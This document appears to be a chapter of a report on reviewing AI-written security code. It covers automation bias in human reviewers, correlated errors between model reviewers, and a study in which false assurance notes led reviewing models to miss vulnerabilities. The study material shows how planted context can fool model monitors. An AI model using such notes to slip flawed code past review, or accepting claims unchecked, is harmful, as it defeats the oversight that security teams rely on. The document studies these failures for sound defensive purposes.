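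A reviewer who starts catching more errors may have become better at recognising them, or may just be objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each output arouses some suspicion and that the reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some flawed code looks fine and some correct code looks odd.

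Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects (hits) and F the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects (the reviewer's own false alarms). If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, the reviewer's ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer who lowers the threshold raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged.

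Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. These numbers are invented:

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.3 |
| Warning that the model makes mistakes | 70 of 100 | 198 of 900 | 1.3 |
| Better evidence, such as test results | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 2.5 |

With the warning, the reviewer catches 20 more errors but also rejects 108 more correct outputs, and is no better at telling the two apart. Counting only the errors caught would make the warning look effective.

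The warning may still be worth giving. If each missed flaw costs $3,000 on average, as in the earlier example, and each needless objection wastes half an hour, or $50, the warning prevents $60,000 in losses and costs $5,400. But if a better model gets only ten of the 1,000 outputs wrong, the warning leads the reviewer to catch just two more errors and make about 119 more needless objections. The benefit and the cost are then about $6,000 each. General warnings lose their value as models improve, so reviewers increasingly need help that raises d′.

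### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. In the ordinary conditions, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

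People picked the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw wrong advice immediately, 27% when they saw it with forcing, and 49% when they had no advice. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

Accuracy over all the questions was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the advice was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. People rejected both wrong and right advice more often, but the increase was larger for wrong advice (from 36% to 52%) than for right advice (from about 28% to 33%). Forcing probably improved their judgement a little as well as making them more sceptical.

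Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a team that chooses its review tool based on engineers' preferences may choose badly. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others, at least in finding the best replacement.

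More recent tests with language models are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group had no questions.

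According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. However, the group given those questions did significantly better than the "what if" group but not significantly better than the control group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think either set of questions is better than none. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group given them had the highest rate of over-reliance.

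Milder measures have had mixed results too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people worked on logic questions and numerical estimates. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing which answers to accept. Some participants became more confident after a bad choice. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), the highlighting and the implied answers also often slowed people down.

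*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer can help them spot flawed claims. The wording of these questions probably matters a great deal. An engineer can answer "Are you sure?" without looking at the code, but has to read the function to answer "Which line compares the token's owner with the named account?"

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

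*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, an explanation made no difference to over-reliance, because following it took about as much effort as solving the maze. In harder mazes, it reduced over-reliance, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

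These results fit the earlier inequality. An explanation helps when it reduces the effort of checking the answer, but it can do harm if it only makes the answer sound better.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations written by GPT-4o. The researchers gave 308 people obscure factual questions with right or wrong answers from the model, and recorded how often people's final answer agreed with it:

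| What came with the model's answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, which probably explains why so many agreed with the wrong answers. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, the opposite of the warning's effect. Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time.

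Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People did better on these questions, presumably because they could spot the mistake without looking anything up.

The model's reasons for calling the reset function safe were consistent and true, so they offered no such clue. The engineer could instead ask for a list of OWASP's requirements with the line of code that enforces each one. If the model lists no line for linking a token to its user, the engineer sees the gap at once, and if it lists the wrong line, the engineer can read that line in a few seconds.

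### What code reviewers find

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change that contained one of two planted vulnerabilities. One was an SQL injection, where text typed by a user can become part of a database command. The other was a missing check on a number supplied by the user. Both arise because the program uses input without validating it, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing check.

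The researchers then told everyone who had missed a flaw that the code contained a vulnerability. Of the 28 who had missed the injection, 13 now found it, compared with seven of the 52 who had missed the other flaw, a missing check. That left 45 of the 66 reviewers who had not found the missing check. Inattention can't explain all of those misses, since these people knew there was something to find. The fault in the reset function is also a missing check, and it doesn't match a well-known pattern like SQL injection.

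Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested what happens when reviewers know from the start that they should look for security problems. They planted two vulnerabilities in one change. The code disclosed sensitive data, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The 150 reviewers received different instructions:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the disclosed data | Found the weak algorithm |
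|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a checklist drawn from OWASP's | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a short checklist for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues say the instruction made detection "eight times" more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the flaw rose about fifteenfold for the disclosed data and threefold for the weak algorithm. These are large gains from a short instruction, though we can't tell from counts of flaws found whether reviewers also raised more needless objections.

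The checklists produced no statistically significant improvement, even when the researchers tailored one to the flaws in the code under review. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. But the reviewers' comments suggest that a checklist might not help much, because several people who missed the weak algorithm didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and a reminder to check the algorithm doesn't supply that knowledge. An item with an exact test to try, such as submitting one user's token with another user's name, might help more.

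A model's comments can also direct a reviewer's attention, sometimes away from other defects. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The small programs they reviewed contained planted quality problems, mostly ones that make code harder to maintain. Developers started some of the reviews with comments from GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average.

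Developers who started from GPT-4's comments kept 89% of the issues it had reported. Their finished reviews typically included 50% of the planted problems, the same as reviews by developers who worked alone. If people and model had missed problems independently, the two together would have found about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). Instead, the developers mostly looked at the code GPT-4 had commented on. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews, and the additional problems they reported were mostly minor. They took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 for developers who worked alone, although this difference was not statistically significant.

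In another version of the test, the researchers gave developers comments that covered every planted problem and presented them as machine-written, and the developers usually kept them all. Starting from a model's comments therefore does little harm if the model misses almost nothing, and models in late 2026 miss far less than GPT-4 did. The danger remains for flaws the model overlooks, such as the missing line in the reset function, because it leaves no comment there and its comments elsewhere may draw the reviewer's attention away.

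Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the code before the model's comments. Developers may dislike this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which developers generally preferred to have the model's review up front, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

### Recording a verdict first and adding a second person

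A team can keep the reviewer's judgement independent by hiding the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own and the reason for it. If the two verdicts differ, the reviewer has a specific question to investigate.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a stricter arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI system's advice breaks the tie. The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false news headlines. They calculated that the arrangement would have been right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the system's advice and then decided for themselves.

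Most of the gain from adding an independent tiebreaker came from cases where people would otherwise have ignored good advice. When the AI system was right and people had first disagreed with it, only 34% changed their minds, while the tiebreaker sided with the system 71% of the time. This required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

But when the AI system was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than giving people its advice. It did better overall because the system was right 77% of the time. A security team should hesitate to copy it, since wrongly labeling code safe may do far more harm than wrongly labeling it unsafe. If the first reviewer and the model both classify the reset function as safe, the second person never sees it.

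For consequential changes, a team can require two people to approve, so that either can block the change. Suppose each rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, like the unwarned reviewer in the earlier table. If they judge independently, at least one of them rejects 75% of the wrong outputs and 19% of the correct ones. Both figures are better than those of the warned reviewer, who rejected 70% and 22%. Compared with a single unwarned reviewer, two reviewers take twice the reading time and raise more objections to correct outputs.

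A second reviewer adds no benefit if they approve because the first one did. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no significant difference to errors, so adding a person is not enough. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict and should preferably use a different method. For example, one could read the code while the other runs the refusal tests. If they disagree, a test should settle it where possible, because a vote could overrule the only person who noticed the flaw.

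### What training can do, and what official guidance requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training and other ways of improving oversight seem to have inconsistent benefits. This may be partly because "training" covers very different things. Teaching people about automation bias mainly warns them to be more sceptical. After such training, students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events that the aid had failed to announce as untrained students did. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which forcing people to think while making a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

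Training in a specific skill is more likely to raise d′. An engineer who learns why MD5 is unsafe, or how to test a token with two accounts, can recognise flaws they would otherwise have missed. Practice on planted flaws also gives prompt feedback, which everyday security work rarely does. But training can't give reviewers more time or supply information about the system that they haven't been shown.

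OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models discusses over-reliance under "Misinformation" and recommends human oversight, automatic validation and training for reviewers. The generative AI profile that NIST, the American standards institute, published in 2024 names automation bias, over-reliance and algorithm aversion as risks.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that human overseers can override the output and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act gives no explicit guidance on how providers should create that awareness, and providers may have an incentive to make overseers too sceptical. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, Article 14 also requires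 two competent people to confirm the result separately.

Most ordinary security tools fall outside Article 14. A coding assistant or an alert-triage agent is not high-risk just because it does security work. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that also evaluates employees' behaviour might be high-risk for that reason.

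### Review when there is too much to read

Some people argue that human review inevitably becomes a formality once models produce more than anyone can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers some support for this from 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no sign of AI use. AI-assisted changes were also typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive any human review.

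Fewer comments may mean that reviewers paid less attention, as the paper suggests, but the code could also have improved, or an automated reviewer could have already made the obvious points. Comments also declined on changes made without AI, so the source of the code can't be the only cause. Still, the prevalence effect makes reduced attention plausible, since people who almost never find an error tend to miss more of those that remain.

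The opposing view is that reviewers can concentrate on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review 200 changes, of which 20 affect security. One change in ten is flawed. A missed flaw costs $3,000 in a security change and $50 in any other. Suppose also that the chance of finding a flaw in t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/30), so that 30 minutes of reading exposes 63% of flaws:

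| How the team spends its 40 hours | Minutes per security change | Minutes per other change | Security flaws caught | Loss prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time on every change | 12 | 12 | 33% | $2,300 |
| Most of the time on security changes | 90 | 3 | 95% | $5,800 |

The team prevents about two and a half times as much loss in the same hours. Even if it recognised only half of the security changes, gave those 90 minutes each and divided the remaining time equally among the rest, it would still prevent about $3,750 of loss.

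The sorting shouldn't depend on the model's rating of its own output, because a flaw it has missed would then also escape close review. A team can instead sort by facts that the model doesn't assess, such as whether a change affects logins, payments or access rules, or whether it can be undone. This is harder in alert triage, where an important part of the task is finding out which alerts matter. A SOC can still require a person to examine any alert about its most sensitive servers and any action that would be hard to reverse. Random audits of the cases that reviewers barely look at can then show which errors get through.

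Targeting makes better use of the reviewers' time, but they can still have more security changes than they can read carefully. If the team starts producing 1,000 changes a week, 100 of them affecting security, the reviewers' 40 hours allow 24 minutes for each security change if they read nothing else. They would then catch about 55% of the security flaws instead of 95%. To keep catching 95%, the team would have to add reviewers, replace some of the reading with automatic tests, or merge fewer security changes each week.

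## Language models as reviewers of security findings

A team that merges 1,000 changes a week and can read only some of them carefully may have a second model read them all. The model takes minutes and doesn't get tired. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, calls this the dominant industry response to quality problems in AI-written code, but objects that a reviewing model given only the code can check it only against itself, not against what the team wanted.

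When a second model also classifies the password-reset function as safe, its approval is useful to the engineer only if it tends to catch flaws that the first model misses.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Let p be the miss rate of each of two reviewers. If their misses are independent, both miss a given flaw with probability p², so two reviewers who each miss 10% jointly miss 1%. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw is then

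p² + r · p(1 − p)

The second term is the overlap beyond what chance would produce. With r = 0.5, it adds 4.5 percentage points, which brings the joint miss rate to 5.5%.

Dividing by p gives the chance that the second reviewer misses a flaw that the first has already missed, which is p + r(1 − p). The last column below assumes that 10% of functions are flawed and that the models never raise false alarms:

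| r | Both miss a flaw | Second misses what the first missed | Function is flawed although both approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1.1% |

One approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.1%. A second approval lowers it tenfold again if the two reviewers' errors are independent, but by less than half if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

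The value of r can also differ greatly between kinds of flaw, which a single overall figure does not show. Two models might catch nearly every SQL injection between them and both overlook most missing ownership checks. Their agreement about the reset function would then be almost useless, even if r were low overall.

These figures assume that somebody investigates whenever either model objects. If the team acts only when both object, a flaw escapes if either model misses it. This happens 19% of the time with independent misses and 14.5% of the time at r = 0.5, compared with 10% for one model alone. Requiring agreement does reduce false alarms, and *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines how many models should have to agree to balance the two kinds of error.

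### How often models' mistakes coincide

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

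A standard formula converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes. For k models it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Nine models with a correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing a model from another developer reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that switching families does not eliminate shared errors, and that ten models in its main test were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

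*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. A lower miss rate can still outweigh a higher correlation. If two models each miss 2% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, both miss the same flaw about 1.2% of the time. That is close to the 1% for two independent models that each miss 10%.

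Few measurements of the errors that language models share concern security. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on classifying bug reports as security-related or not. Both models were typically wrong on the same report in under 6% of cases. On reports from one project, Derby, the figure was about 10%, and 31 of those 50 shared errors were security problems that both models missed. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most about 4% of Derby reports. Assuming the two models were about equally accurate, the correlation between their errors was between 0.3 and 0.6. Some of the overlap may come from reports that are mislabeled in the dataset.

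Song (2026) tested review directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model, reviewing them in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent, a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

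Together, these two reviews found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The planted errors were general ones. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, and nobody checked its results by hand. Song also could not verify the records of Claude's reviews against raw output.

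Putting these correlations into the joint-miss formula gives a rough idea of what a second model would add if each missed 10%:

| Source | Task | r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| *SynthAVE*, same family | Labelling products | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | Labelling products | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Song, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Finding planted errors | 0.31 | 3.8% |
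| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, Derby | Classifying bug reports | 0.3–0.6 | 3.7–6.4% |

The evidence is more favourable to a second model in searches for vulnerabilities in real code, which none of these tasks involved. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software on a production codebase whose flaws nobody had published, and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive combination found 60.4% of them over two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one model. If all 24 combinations missed some flaws, the true coverage is below 60.4%, because the 265 don't include those flaws.

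Earlier studies differ on whether models catch the same vulnerabilities. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that each model it tested caught some vulnerabilities that the others missed, which supports using several models. In *QuiLL* (2025), models mostly recognised the same vulnerabilities, and no model gave correct reasoning for several others. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), 14 models tried to patch 56 vulnerabilities, and only two of the vulnerabilities were patched by exactly one model.

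A team can estimate r for its own code with the planted flaws described earlier. If two models each miss six of 20 flaws and four of those misses are shared, the joint miss rate is 20%, compared with the 9% expected if the misses were independent. That makes r (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.5. With only 20 flaws this estimate is very rough, but it is better than assuming that r is zero because the models are different.

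### Why different models fail together

Evidence that separate attempts at a task do not fail independently predates language models. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance.

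The most common cause was a geometry mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs from different vendors and in different languages contained this mistake.

Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, which the other two in a trio could usually outvote. Of all the possible trios, 68% never failed. The rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not the one that several shared.

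*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in solutions to 224 programming problems by 12 models. A vote among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, the inputs at the limits of what a program must handle. This is discouraging for security because attackers look for unusual inputs. Both experiments concern writing code, and failures may overlap more or less when models review it.

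Zietsman planted bugs that broke specialist rules and had four models look for them, five times each. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 reviews. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught it, in all five of its reviews, and Claude's output described the swapped values as correct. Tests written from the rules caught every bug, but their author already knew where the bugs were, and the experiment covered only five functions.

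In an earlier round, Zietsman had accidentally left the rules in the functions' descriptions, and removed them because the reviewer was comparing the code with the descriptions. A team can deliberately provide such rules, for example by giving the second model OWASP's requirements along with the reset function, so that it can check the code against them. This matters even more for a company's private rules, such as who may approve a refund, because no model will have learned them in training.

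### When the reviewer receives false notes

A reviewing model often gets other material along with the code, such as a summary by the first model or static analysis output. In the October 2026 study mentioned earlier, Liu and Gao measured what happens when that material is wrong. They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from a public dataset, each with a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI carried out 16,572 audits, each ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

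An analysis program wrote notes on the risky operations in each function, listing the checks that protect an operation and those that are missing. The researchers then varied only the notes:

| Condition | What the model saw besides the function |
|---|---|
| No notes | Nothing |
| All true notes | Everything the analysis program reported |
| Relevant true notes | Only notes on operations affected by the fix |
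| Irrelevant true notes | Only concerns about other operations |
| False assurance | For a vulnerable function, a claim that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | For a fixed function, a claim that an existing check is missing or gives no protection |

The false notes cited particular lines or operations, so a model could refute them by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the last two conditions against true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a false note from the effect of having any note.

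Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. False assurances did more damage than false alarms. They lowered the share of vulnerable functions detected by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and from 75% to 64% for deepseek-chat, though some models were unaffected. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on fixed functions. For deepseek-chat they raised it from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked more closely at the operation in question and found the check there. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances.

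A model that calls almost everything vulnerable has little room to move towards a false alarm, so accuracy alone can mislead. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, relative to true notes:

asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

This measure was developed on four configurations and then tested on seven new models. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 across the seven (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of them.

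The models could often have caught the false assurances. When asked to check each claim on its own, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. The difference in the audits therefore seems to come mainly from which claims the model checked, though it may also arise partly because finding a safeguard that exists can be easier than establishing that none does. Liu and Gao cite other studies in which text surrounding the code swayed model reviewers.

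### Comparison with human automation bias

When a model accepts a false assurance without checking it, the behaviour looks like automation bias in people. Liu and Gao propose a similar explanation, that an assurance gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking, but they acknowledge that the study doesn't demonstrate this. An engineer who skips a check may be tired or busy, saves time by skipping it, and may check more carefully when accountable for the result. Although the model's behaviour is similar, these factors don't explain its verdict, which may instead reflect training that rewards agreement with the user.

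The models also behaved differently from people in some ways. The pilots in the simulator acted on a false fire alert, while the models tended to check false alarms and reject them. People also learn to ignore a system that has raised many false alarms, but the models audited each function separately and had no history of false alarms to learn from.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

Liu and Gao first tried changing the prompt. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. This was the best result among four changes tested on the same functions. On 192 new pairs, the rewording raised detection only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. An engineer who had seen only the first result would have had reason to adopt it. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance had no effect. Removing all assurances didn't help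 either, and it lowered detection by ten percentage points where the assurances had been true.

Having the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes, as in cognitive forcing, raised detection under false assurances by only five points.

Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. In the first call, the model compares each claim with the code, quotes the deciding line, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it audits the function with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for Alibaba's qwen-plus was smaller, from 78% to 84%, and not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls, and deepseek-chat still missed a third of the vulnerable functions.

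In these tests, the models read short functions without seeing the rest of the program or running anything. Most configurations had extended reasoning turned off, and no model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and a real tool's mistakes may be harder to refute. They have submitted the paper for publication, but it has not yet been peer reviewed.

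Models struggle to judge isolated functions even without false notes. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that models judged both versions of a pair correctly in only 6% to 25% of cases. So the experiment with false notes is better evidence of how models treat notes than of how many flaws a 2026 agent with access to the whole codebase would miss.

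Using a separate call to check the first model's claims would not have exposed the flaw in the engineer's reset function, because all three claims were true. The second model should instead check the function against OWASP's requirements and quote the line of code that meets each one, as suggested earlier for the first model.
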